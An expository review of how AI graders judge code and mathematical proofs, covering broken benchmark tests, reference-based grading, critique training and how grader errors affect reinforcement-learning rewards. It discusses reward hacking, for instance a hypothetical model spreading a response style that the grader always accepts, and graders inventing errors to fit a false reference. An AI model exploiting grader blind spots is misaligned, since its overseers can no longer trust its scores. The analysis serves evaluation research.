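When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading.

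*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a check of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which lenient tests were the most common fault. One task is to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a program that still requires one would pass. The post quotes an analysis by Anthropic's model Claude for this example, so its findings seem to depend partly on an AI grader. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a third audit, by the company Datacurve, which found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve publishes a competing benchmark. Its figure counts attempts rather than tasks, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's 30%.

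The table sorts the faults by the kind of error they cause.

| Fault | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | They require a name or method that the task doesn't mention | Rejects correct code |
| Tests too wide | They check features that the task doesn't mention | Rejects correct code |
| Vague description | The tests accept only one of several reasonable readings | Rejects correct code |
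| Unstable setup | A test fails on another operating system or version of Python | Rejects correct code |
| Tests too lenient | They never try the behaviour that the task requires | Accepts wrong code |

The same set of tests can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones, for example if it requires a particular function name but never checks how the program handles empty input. These errors can partly cancel out in a benchmark's average score, but not in a single verdict that decides whether someone uses a program or whether a model in training gets a reward.

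### Comparing a program with a reference program

Where tests are missing or poor, a grader can compare the response with a reference program. This comparison is difficult because a task specifies only the correct output for each input, so two correct programs can use different names, kinds of loop or algorithms.

Older automatic methods measure how similar the two texts are, and Tong and Zhang use their sentence task to show why this fails. One correct program goes through the sentence a character at a time and looks nothing like the reference. It scores 0.231 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. Another program copies the reference but leaves out the step that turns the sorted letters back into a word, so it crashes on every input, yet it scores 0.779.

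A language model can try to compare what the programs do. In *ICE-Score*, Zhuo (2023) gives the model the task, the response and, optionally, a reference program. The model must identify what the task requires, check whether the code covers all of it, and assign a score from 0 to 4. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) calls this direct assessment and combines it with other strategies. Tong and Zhang's CodeJudge uses separate prompts for the analysis and the verdict. In response to the first, the model reports each requirement the code fails to meet, with a reference as an optional aid. In response to the second, it gives a verdict based on that report.

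A good grader would compare `split()` in the first program with `split(' ')` in the reference, check whether the difference can ever change the output, and find that it does when the input contains a double space. The grader would also have to recognise that the character-by-character program behaves exactly like the reference, although almost every line is different. With a reference, ICE-Score gave both that correct program and the crashing one 3 out of 4. Without a reference, it gave 2 to both the crashing program and a function that did nothing.

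### Whether the reference program helps

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI graders in software engineering, states that a reference program does not generally improve the grading of code. It cites one study for this, ICE-Score, whose author also co-wrote the review.

The study supports the claim only in part. Zhuo had GPT-3.5 grade programs in four languages for HumanEval, a set of introductory problems, and compared its scores with test results using Kendall's tau. When he calculated tau separately for each problem and averaged the results, it was 0.336 without a reference and 0.330 with one. When he pooled the programs for all the problems, the reference raised tau from 0.313 to 0.409, with increases in all four languages. The reference made scores more comparable between problems, which matters for setting a single pass mark for a whole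 benchmark, but it didn't help the grader rank several attempts at one problem, which best-of-n selection requires.

Tong and Zhang found clearer gains a year later, also with GPT-3.5. They tested three prompts on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, and on two harder sets, APPS and BigCodeBench. The table shows how often the grader's verdict agreed with the tests.

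| Prompt | HumanEval-X, without → with reference | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 65.2% → 76.0% | 40.3% → 52.7% | 41.7% → 65.8% |
| ICE-Score | 62.5% → 70.9% | 52.0% → 60.0% | 46.5% → 66.9% |
| CodeJudge | 73.1% → 80.6% | 57.0% → 68.3% | 54.6% → 74.6% |

The reference helped in all nine comparisons. It probably did more to help the grader tell right from wrong programs on APPS, where CodeJudge's correlation with the test results rose from 0.153 to 0.354, than on BigCodeBench, where it rose from 0.317 to 0.392. Agreement rose most on BigCodeBench, but agreement also rises when a grader merely passes a more realistic share of the programs.

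On CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks from Stack Overflow, adding the reference made all three prompts perform worse. CodeJudge's tau fell from 0.538 to 0.457, and it also fell with three other models as graders. CoNaLa uses a different standard, experienced developers' ratings of each program's usefulness from 0 to 4. Tong and Zhang suggest that the grader paid too much attention to differences from the reference. This resembles the result for proofs, where a reference solution alone gave little indication of how much credit an incomplete attempt deserved. Zhuo found that adding a reference made almost no difference on the same tasks, and reports that developers rated the references themselves only 3.4 out of 4 on average.

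A reference seems to help a grader decide whether code is correct, but to be of no help or even harmful when the grader is judging how useful the code is. The evidence is old, though, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. Tong and Zhang also read 600 of CodeJudge's mistakes. In 53% of them the grader had misread what the code did, in 26% it had misunderstood the task, and in 21% it had required unnecessary error handling. A reference program shows what the task requires but not what the response does, so it should help most with the 26%.

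### Are AI graders biased against human-written code?

Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge 2,686 functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. To imitate code review, where there is no reference, the researchers showed the graders only the task and the function. The best grader, GPT-4-turbo, agreed only weakly with the test results (a kappa of 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python) and accepted half of the wrong Java functions.

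They also report that AI graders underrate human-written code. For each grader and each source of code, they subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the grader accepted. On the Java functions, the average difference for the five better graders was between +0.24 and +0.33 for each model's code, and −0.45 for human-written code.

Much of this contrast comes from the study's design. The researchers had removed every problem whose human solution failed the tests, so all the human-written functions counted as correct and the score on them could not be above zero. A grader that accepts 60% of all functions at random would score −0.40 on the human code. If 30% of the AI-written functions pass the tests, it would score +0.30 on those, even though it accepts both kinds of code at the same rate.

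It is fairer to compare rejection rates for correct code only. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct. It rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, human and AI-written combined, so its rate for the correct AI-written ones must have been below 28%. The remaining gap may reflect problem difficulty rather than a bias against human style. People had solved every problem in the set, including the hard ones, whereas the models' correct solutions presumably came more often from easy problems, which are also easier to grade. Crupi and colleagues instead suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Comparing correct human and AI solutions to the same problems would test their explanation.

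Another of their experiments shows that the way code is written does affect the verdict. They took correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. When the researchers inserted a bug instead, each model rejected at least 88% of the functions. But GPT-3.5 also rejected about half of the harmless rewrites, so some of its success with the bugs came from a general tendency to reject code.

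### A marking scheme for each bug

Shi and colleagues at Google studied patches that an AI system wrote for bugs in the company's own software. Tools called sanitizers had found the bugs by checking running programs for faults such as the use of a variable before it has a value. Graders received only patches that made the failing test pass, and they decided whether each one was a valid fix.

In a pilot, three of the paper's authors judged 52 patches for five bugs. Each independently wrote a marking scheme from the bug report and the reference fix. Their agreement was poor, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.31. They disagreed about what caused a bug, whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and which style or design requirements to enforce, and they sometimes misunderstood the code.

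The disagreement came largely from the schemes. Two raters using the same scheme had a kappa between 0.53 and 0.84, but when one rater judged the patches twice with different schemes, the kappa between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. The three raters then discussed their disagreements and wrote shared schemes, each with the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters using the shared schemes reached a kappa of 0.66. The paper does not state whether the new raters were also authors. All these figures are rough because there were only five bugs, so a dispute over one requirement could change the verdict on many patches.

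For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a scheme for each of 50 bugs from the bug's description and the reference fix. One of six authors edited each draft, and a second person checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median change amounted to 14% of the draft's length and the largest to 70%. Most of the work was cutting, with deletions in 39 schemes, rewording in 14 and additions in only three. Some schemes needed several kinds of edit:

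| Purpose of the edit | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Remove requirements that a correct fix doesn't need, such as extra tests or comments | 31 |
| Allow fixes that differ from the reference | 10 |
| Correct false statements, such as a wrong cause for the bug | 9 |
| Clarify the scope, such as which files a patch may change | 6 |
| Make wording and format consistent | 5 |

The editors left some matters of taste in the schemes. The paper's sample scheme is for a bug in which a variable has no starting value, and it requires the patch to set the value in the class definition. A patch that set it in every constructor (the code that runs when the program creates an object) would also fix the bug but would fail this scheme. In this study, a "valid" patch must work and also be acceptable by Google's standards.

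### How well the AI grader matched the raters

Three authors then judged each of 115 patches for 48 of the bugs, using the edited schemes and without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. All three agreed on 81 patches, and they settled the other 34 by discussion. In the end they accepted 44 and rejected 71. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same patches with four kinds of guidance.

| Guidance for the AI grader | Kappa, 81 unanimous patches | Kappa, all 115 | Precision, all | Recall, all |
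|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited scheme | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Draft scheme, unedited | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Draft scheme without the set sections | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Reference fix only | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Across all 115 patches, grading with an unedited scheme worked no better than grading with the reference fix it came from. The human edits mainly raised recall, which makes sense because most of them removed needless requirements. With the edited schemes, the grader rejected only 3 of the 44 valid patches but accepted 22 of the 71 invalid ones.

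The paper's abstract gives the kappa of 0.75 first, but that figure leaves out the 34 disputed patches, on which the grader matched the agreed verdict only 19 times. The 0.57, which includes them, is a better guide to how the grader would do on new patches, since nobody knows in advance which ones people will dispute. The individual raters' kappa with the final verdicts averaged 0.76 across all the patches, but this is somewhat inflated because each rater had helped decide those verdicts.

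All the raters in the main study were authors of the paper, and members of the same team had edited the schemes that both the raters and the AI grader used. Sharing a scheme raises agreement even where its requirements are debatable, as with Ma and colleagues' proofs. Engineers outside the team who used their own schemes would probably agree with the grader less. The study also covers only one company, one repair system and a narrow class of bugs.

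The repair system wrote 1,000 patches for the 50 bugs, and 504 of them passed the tests. Shi and colleagues then applied the grader to those 504, and it rejected 219, or 43.5%. In the smaller sample, the grader rejected 45% of patches and the human raters rejected 62%, so the share of the 504 that are invalid by the team's standards may be well above 43.5%. A patch that is invalid by those standards may still work. About 61% of the grader's rejections were for breaking a requirement in the scheme, often one about style or design, and about 27% were for hiding the bug or missing its cause.

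### Running the tests and reading the code

The Google system combines the two methods by having the AI grader check only patches that have passed a test. The raters considered 38% of the 115 passing patches valid. The AI grader accepted 63 of the 115, and the raters considered 65% of those valid. It also rejected three patches that the raters considered valid. Someone who then reviewed the accepted patches by hand would have 63 to read instead of 115.

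Rule-based checkers for final answers rarely accept a wrong answer, so it makes sense to have a language model recheck their rejections. Tests often accept wrong code, so their acceptances need rechecking. Where tests are too narrow, as in many SWE-bench Verified problems, their rejections need rechecking too. A language model that reads the task along with the error message "cannot import name 'get_annotation'" could detect that the task never mentions that name. Letting the model overrule the test on this basis would be risky, because the rest of the tests have not run and the solution may have other faults. The model could instead flag the test for repair.

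The grader can also make mistakes that running the code would prevent. It rejected five of the Google patches, giving as one reason that they would not compile, although all five had passed a test and so must have compiled. Its prompt contained the bug, the patch and the scheme, but no record of the test run. Adding that record is an obvious improvement, and He and colleagues recommend also giving AI graders the output of other programming tools.

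A reference program is also more useful when a computer runs it, because anyone can then give the reference and the response the same new inputs and compare their outputs. For the program with `split()`, a sentence with a double space would show whether the two programs differ, so nobody would have to judge whether they look equivalent. A language model can suggest such inputs. Tong and Zhang describe an existing tool, EvalPlus, that uses language models and small random changes to expand a set of handwritten tests. Comparing outputs works only if the task has one right output for each input, and a fault in the reference will still produce wrong verdicts.

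More tests would have settled few of the 34 disputes over patches at Google, because only two were about whether the code worked. In 15 cases a rater had overlooked a requirement in the scheme, in nine the raters disagreed about unnecessary changes, and in eight the scheme was unclear.

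## Critiques written with a reference

The AI grader in the Google study wrongly claimed that five patches would not compile, but it may still have been right to reject them. Besides a verdict, a critique usually includes the location of the error and an explanation of it. A grader can get one of these right and the others wrong.

### A right verdict with an invented error

In an invented example, the problem asks for the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are multiples of 3 or 5. The reference answer is 2,418. The response has four steps:

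1. There are 33 multiples of 3, and they add up to 1,683.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5, and they add up to 1,050.
3. Both sums include the multiples of 15. These are 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75, which add up to 225.
4. The answer is 1,683 + 1,050 − 225 = 2,508.

Step 3 leaves out 90, so the response subtracts 225 where it should subtract 315. Here are three critiques a grader might write:

| Critique | Verdict | Location | Explanation |
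|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. Step 1 misses a multiple of 3, since there are 34." | Right | Wrong | False |
| "Wrong. Step 3 adds its five numbers incorrectly. They make 315." | Right | Right | False |
| "Wrong. Step 3 leaves out 90." | Right | Right | True |

The step marked wrong in the first critique is correct, because the 34th multiple of 3 is 102. A grader could write this critique after noticing only that 2,508 differs from the reference answer. All three critiques get full marks if researchers score only the verdicts, but anyone who acted on the first one would change that correct step and leave the real mistake in place.

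Correct verdicts on code can also come with explanations that contain false claims. For *Solver to System* (2026), an expert examined 20 cases in which a model had correctly called a corrupted program for solving differential equations invalid. Ten of the explanations came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In this tiny sample, the expert found false claims in four explanations, and an AI grader found them in six.

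### Using references to produce critiques

By 2023, researchers were using references to train models that write critiques. The prompt for *Prometheus* (2023) contains the response to be graded, a reference answer that deserves 5 out of 5, and a description of each score. The model writes feedback and then gives a score, and it needs a reference every time. *CritiqueLLM* (2023) describes a way to do without one. GPT-4 wrote critiques with a reference in the prompt, and further prompts turned these into critiques that do not rely on the reference. The researchers then trained one model on both kinds.

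Many early AI critics were unreliable. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) broke critiques into separate claims and assessed each one. They found that critiques by open-source models often contained factual errors.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to mathematics and added a filter. Their system, SCRIT, works as follows:

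1. Seven models solve each problem, and the researchers sort the solutions by whether the final answer is right. They keep problems with at least one right and one wrong solution.
2. Qwen2.5-72B receives a solution to criticise, along with a different solution that has the right answer. This second solution is the reference. The model first notes its main ideas and the likely pitfalls.
3. The model checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error.
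4. It gives a verdict and the number of the wrong step, and then writes a correction that keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.
5. The same model reads the correction without the reference. The researchers discard the critique unless the model finds the correction entirely right.
6. They train the model to write the surviving critiques from the problem and the solution alone.

The references in SCRIT are therefore solutions by other models, chosen for their final answers. Nobody checked the reasoning in them.

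The filter kept 342,000 of 665,000 critiques. It kept 91.8% of those on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, but only 27.1% of those on olympiad problems, so the critic got much less training on hard problems. Tang and colleagues then balanced the numbers of right and wrong solutions, which left 170,000 training examples.

They tested how well the critic located errors in human-labeled solutions. On a flawed solution, it had to identify the first wrong step to within one step and write a valid correction. On a correct solution, it had to report no error. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

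| Critic | Error location score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B before training | 37.8% |
| After training on critiques written without a reference | 38.7% |
| After training on critiques written with a reference | 45.1% |
| o1-mini, for comparison | 58.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement depended on the reference, although the critic was not given one during the test. Without a reference, Qwen tended to approve wrong solutions, and a model trained on such critiques learns to do the same.

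*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) found a similar result for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The researchers trained agents on a stronger model's critiques of their actions. The critic could see the correct actions and the criteria for success. Removing this information reduced the agents' success by 7.5% on average, while shortening the critic's detailed instructions had a much smaller effect.

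### What the filter misses

The second critique in the invented example would probably pass SCRIT's filter, because its correction would replace 225 with 315 and reach the correct answer, 2,418. But the critique's explanation is false, since the five numbers in step 3 do add up to 225. A critic that has seen 315 in the reference can copy it without understanding why step 3 produced a lower number.

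The filter has a similar weakness with correct solutions. As defined by Tang and colleagues, it depends only on the correction, so a critic could report a nonexistent error in a correct solution, "fix" it, and still pass.

A more direct filter compares the corrected answer with the known one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revises its answer after reading a weaker model's critique, and the researchers check whether the revised answer is right. They note that this check alone can keep vague or irrelevant critiques that did not cause the improvement. The strong model may have noticed its own mistake on the second attempt. They therefore also require each critique to be relevant and useful as guidance. In the invented example, this requirement would probably remove the first critique but might not remove the second, which points the reader to the right step.

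The same problem can arise when a critic is rewarded for successful repairs. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic trained with rewards for correct verdicts and for feedback that helps another model fix the solution. Still, the critic learned to locate errors quite well without step-by-step labels, so useful feedback and accurate error location tend to go together.

The filter helps even though it is imperfect. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training examples, SCRIT's error location score was 40.2% with the filter and 37.2% without it, and the lower score was no better than before training. The filter removes many critiques that approve every step except the last, which they reject because the answer doesn't match the reference. It presumably also discards some good critiques, in which the model finds the real error but makes a mistake in the correction.

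The known answers can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues had one model solve the problems and another score the solutions, then treated the answers from high-scoring solutions as correct. When people checked 100 of these answers, about 85 were right. If that rate holds for the whole set, about one problem in seven has a wrong answer in the key and a flawed solution as its reference.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how a false reference affects critiques. Three models wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 hard physics questions. In one test, the researchers took 50 sound solutions and gave seven graders a wrong final answer to the same question, describing it as known to be correct. The share of solutions in which graders reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly rejected cases, the grader placed the error in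 a reasoning step instead of the conclusion, inventing an error to explain the mismatch, much like the first critique in the table.

False references can also cause graders to miss errors. In 177 cases, a grader without a reference had correctly identified the faulty step in a solution with a wrong answer. When the researchers presented that wrong answer as the correct one, graders accepted the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when they were given the true answer.

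### Checking whether reported errors exist

A more demanding approach is to train a second model to check the explanations. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for a grader that scores mathematical proofs without reference solutions. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

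The grader lists the errors it finds and then gives a score. At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded it for using the right format and for matching the expert's score. The reward for the score was

R = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

If a proof deserves 0.5 and the grader gives it 0.5, the reward is 1, even if the error the grader describes does not exist. Training on this reward alone does not discourage invented errors.

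Experts therefore also rated the grader's critiques, and the researchers trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to imitate these ratings. A critique got 0 if all the errors it reported were unfounded and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 if every reported error was real, the wording was accurate, and the score fit the errors. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a critique with the right score but only invented errors no longer earned any reward.

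The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores were as accurate as before. This suggests that the grader had been giving many right scores for partly wrong reasons. But the ratings come from the meta-verifier, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from it. Independent experts might have found a smaller improvement.

A rating of 0.96 also shows little about errors that the grader missed, because the rating measures only whether the reported errors are real. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so a grader that approved every proof would get a perfect rating. In training, the reward for matching the expert's score discourages this.

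*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a reward that could penalise a grader both for missing errors and for inventing them. A second model compares the grader's analysis of a proof with the experts' account of it. This requires experts to record what is wrong with each proof, which in effect brings back a reference, this time for the critique.

### Replacing human labels

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert marking took longer. Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

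1. The grader analyses each proof several times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an error, also several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. The procedure finds the lowest score that any analysis gave. If enough of the analyses with that score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed error, the proof gets 1.
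5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The procedure assumes that repeated analyses have a reasonable chance of finding a real flaw, and that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The second assumption seems plausible. In the invented example, someone who reads that step 3 leaves out 90 can confirm it immediately.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of eight independent analyses has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a proof, the meta-verifier is always right, and two valid analyses are enough to mark the proof down. At least two analyses will find the flaw 74% of the time, and the proof will lose marks. Exactly one will find it 20% of the time, and the proof will go to an expert or be discarded. None will find it 6% of the time, and the proof will get full marks. If each analysis has only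 a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the proof will get full marks 66% of the time.

Repeated runs of one model are also unlikely to be independent. Grayzel's three graders came from different companies but often accepted the same flawed proofs, and eight runs of one grader probably miss the same errors even more often. More runs will not reveal an error that the model misses every time.

The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues state that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. Experts examined the final model's best proofs for 24 competition problems. The model fully solved 20 of them, and those proofs passed all 64 of its own checks. For the other four, it usually identified real faults in its own work. These results are encouraging, although 24 problems are few and the experts saw only the best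 proof for each.

Human judgement still shaped the automatic labels, because the grader and meta-verifier first trained on proofs and critiques that experts had scored. Using the method on a new kind of problem would probably require expert labels at the start, and experts to check a sample of the later labels.

### Finding the first wrong step

Independent tests of error location usually compare the step a grader names as the first error with a human label. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 responses by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematically trained annotators, who had the official solutions, marked all 1,860 steps. The AI graders saw only the problem and the response.

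Yeadon and colleagues tested eight graders on all 237 of their physics solutions, with and without the correct final answer. They never gave the graders a worked solution. The table combines the two studies and covers only flawed responses.

| Grader | Reference | Noticed an error | Named the exact first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | None | 93.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | None | 90.5% | 52.5% |
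| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | None | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | None | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Average of eight graders, physics | None | 61.9% | 26.1% |
| Same eight graders, physics | Final answer | 83.6% | 37.9% |

GPT-5 noticed an error in 148 of the 158 flawed mathematics responses but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 99. Part of this gap comes from the prompts. Pandit and colleagues had graders mark every step to measure whether they noticed an error, but asked directly for the first wrong step to measure location. When they instead used the first step that GPT-5 had marked wrong, its balanced accuracy on location rose from 70.6% to 76.7%. Some weaker graders did worse with this method.

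Weak graders mostly failed by approving everything, especially claims without enough support. In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an identity held in general but had shown this at only one point. The grader Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Longer reasoning helped more than repeated quick attempts. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's score for marking steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while majority votes over as many as 16 quick attempts hardly changed the score. DeepSeek's repeated analyses could still help, because its procedure can act on an error found in only a few analyses if the meta-verifier confirms it, whereas a majority vote would discard that error.

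In the physics test, having the final answer helped graders detect flawed solutions much more than it helped them locate the errors. A program that only compared final answers, without reading any steps, would have flagged all 83 solutions with wrong answers, none of the 24 that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and none of the 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.888, higher than the graders' average of 0.796.

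The graders seem to have done something similar. With the reference answer, they detected errors about 30 percentage points more often in solutions with wrong answers. In the 24 solutions with right answers, detection fell by about 8 points, though with so few cases this could be chance. The graders also blamed a step after the true first error more often, in 35% of flawed solutions compared with 21% without the reference answer. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the experiment does not establish this.

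A worked solution might help more than a final answer alone, because it lets the grader compare intermediate results, but neither study tested this. In the invented example, the number 315 in a worked solution would lead the grader straight to step 3, while the final answer shows only that some step is wrong.

Human labels limit how precisely anyone can measure error location. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted. In a case from *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), a human put a mistake about the sign of the sine at step 2. An AI tutor described the same mistake correctly but put it at step 3, so the test counted its critique as wrong.

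Tang and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which a critique named the right step but got the error wrong. On a problem about handshakes, one critic agreed with the human label, but its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer was 12. Their test therefore allows a difference of one step but requires a valid correction.

Yeadon and colleagues repeated their analysis on 19 solutions for which the physicists, a separate AI review and the final adjudication had all chosen the same step, making the labels especially reliable. On these, the graders found the exact step 38% of the time without the reference answer and 63% with it. Doubtful labels therefore lower the scores considerably, but they don't explain why the reference answer helped.

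Newer graders can do quite well without a reference. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to name the first wrong step of a proof or declare it correct. Its answers matched expert-verified labels on 72.3% of 350 olympiad problems and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. These figures include correct proofs, so they are not comparable with the location figures in the table.

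Their system, FaithSieve, raised the results to 81.4% and 84.5% by having Lean check individual steps. The system splits the proof into small inferences, picks out the earliest suspicious ones and translates them into Lean. Checking small steps matters because Lean can prove directly that a implies c even when the proof's own argument, from a to b and then from b to c, is wrong.

The translation can also change the meaning of a step, so a language model scores how faithful it is:

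S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C the conclusion, and H the overall meaning, each from 0 to 1. If P is 0.9, C is 0.4 and H is 0.8, then S is 0.48. When S is too low, the system revises the translation before relying on Lean's result. A Lean proof can then support the critique's explanation of a particular step, though a language model still decides whether the translation is faithful.

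## Using the grades as a training reward

Training a model on grades shifts it towards whatever the grader accepts, so the grader's error rate, measured on a fixed set of responses, can be out of date soon after training starts.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 40% of problems correctly. The grader judges every response correctly except those in one unusual style, which it always accepts. One response in a hundred has this style, and all of these are wrong, so the grader would be 99% accurate on a test. During training, a response in the unusual style always earns the reward, while an ordinary one earns it only about 40% of the time, so the style becomes more common. If it spreads to 90% of responses, the grader will be wrong about 90% of responses, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

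### A simple model of faulty rewards

Let a be the grader's false positive rate among wrong responses, and b its false negative rate among correct ones. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct response earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

A perfect grader has a J of 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the average learning signal shrinks to 70% but still pushes the model towards correct responses. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below 0 they push the model towards wrong responses. The scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the size of the signal changes further.

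In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the errors two graders made on one model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers (0%) and rejected 52 correct ones (10.4%). A language model accepted 168 wrong answers (33.6%) and rejected 81 correct ones (16.2%). Putting these percentages into the formula gives 0.896 for the rule-based checker and 0.502 for the language model.

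Both results are too high because the percentages are shares of all 500 answers, although Gupta and Joshi's summary can be read as giving rates among the wrong and the correct answers. The 0.896 and 0.502 are the graders' accuracies. If half of the 500 answers were correct, the rule checker rejected 52 of 250 correct answers, which makes b 0.208 and J about 0.79. Under the same assumption, the language model accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.004. No other split of the 500 would raise its J above about 0.04, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling which of these answers were correct. Cai and colleagues describe the language model as receiving only the problem and the solution, so the result does not show how well a language model compares an answer with a reference.

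The formula also assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and not on its style, length or topic. This is rarely true of real graders. Rule-based checkers, for instance, keep rejecting correct answers written in the same forms. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight responses to the same problem, in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this correlation.

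The assumption covers only random errors, which the model cannot learn to cause. The model can exploit an error if it depends on something the model can learn to produce, such as the style in the invented example. That grader starts with a J of about 0.98, but J alone does not show whether the model can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

### How much random error a model tolerates

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so that wrong responses earned the reward and correct ones earned nothing. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Here a and b are both 0.4, so J is only 0.2. When the researchers reversed half of the rewards, J was zero and the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

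The result may depend heavily on the model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4. In another experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that many of the problems were in the Qwen model's training data. A good MATH-500 score from a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught it much mathematics.

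In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) avoided mathematics for similar reasons. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed some of the test results at random. They measured the model's average test score on 90 other problems, using the true results. Reversing the results for whole groups of responses 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by about two. Both estimates are rough, and the margin of error at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

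Errors on single responses lowered the score more than errors on whole groups. When the researchers reversed all the results of 10% of responses, chosen individually, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When they reversed the results of 10% of whole groups, it fell to 0.891. Only two runs had errors on single responses, but another model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

This may be because reversing every grade in a group only swaps the signs of the values used in training. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, those values are +1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for an incorrect one. If 20% of groups are reversed, a correct response still gets 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73 = +1.04 on average, which is 60% of what it would get with accurate grades.

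If all eight responses are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, whether the grader rejects them all or a reversal makes it accept them all. But if the grader mistakenly accepts one, that response gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a wrong response. This may be why false positives tend to do more harm than false negatives on hard problems. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the score was 20.8 when the grader made no errors. At a J of 0.3, it fell to 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives.

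### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

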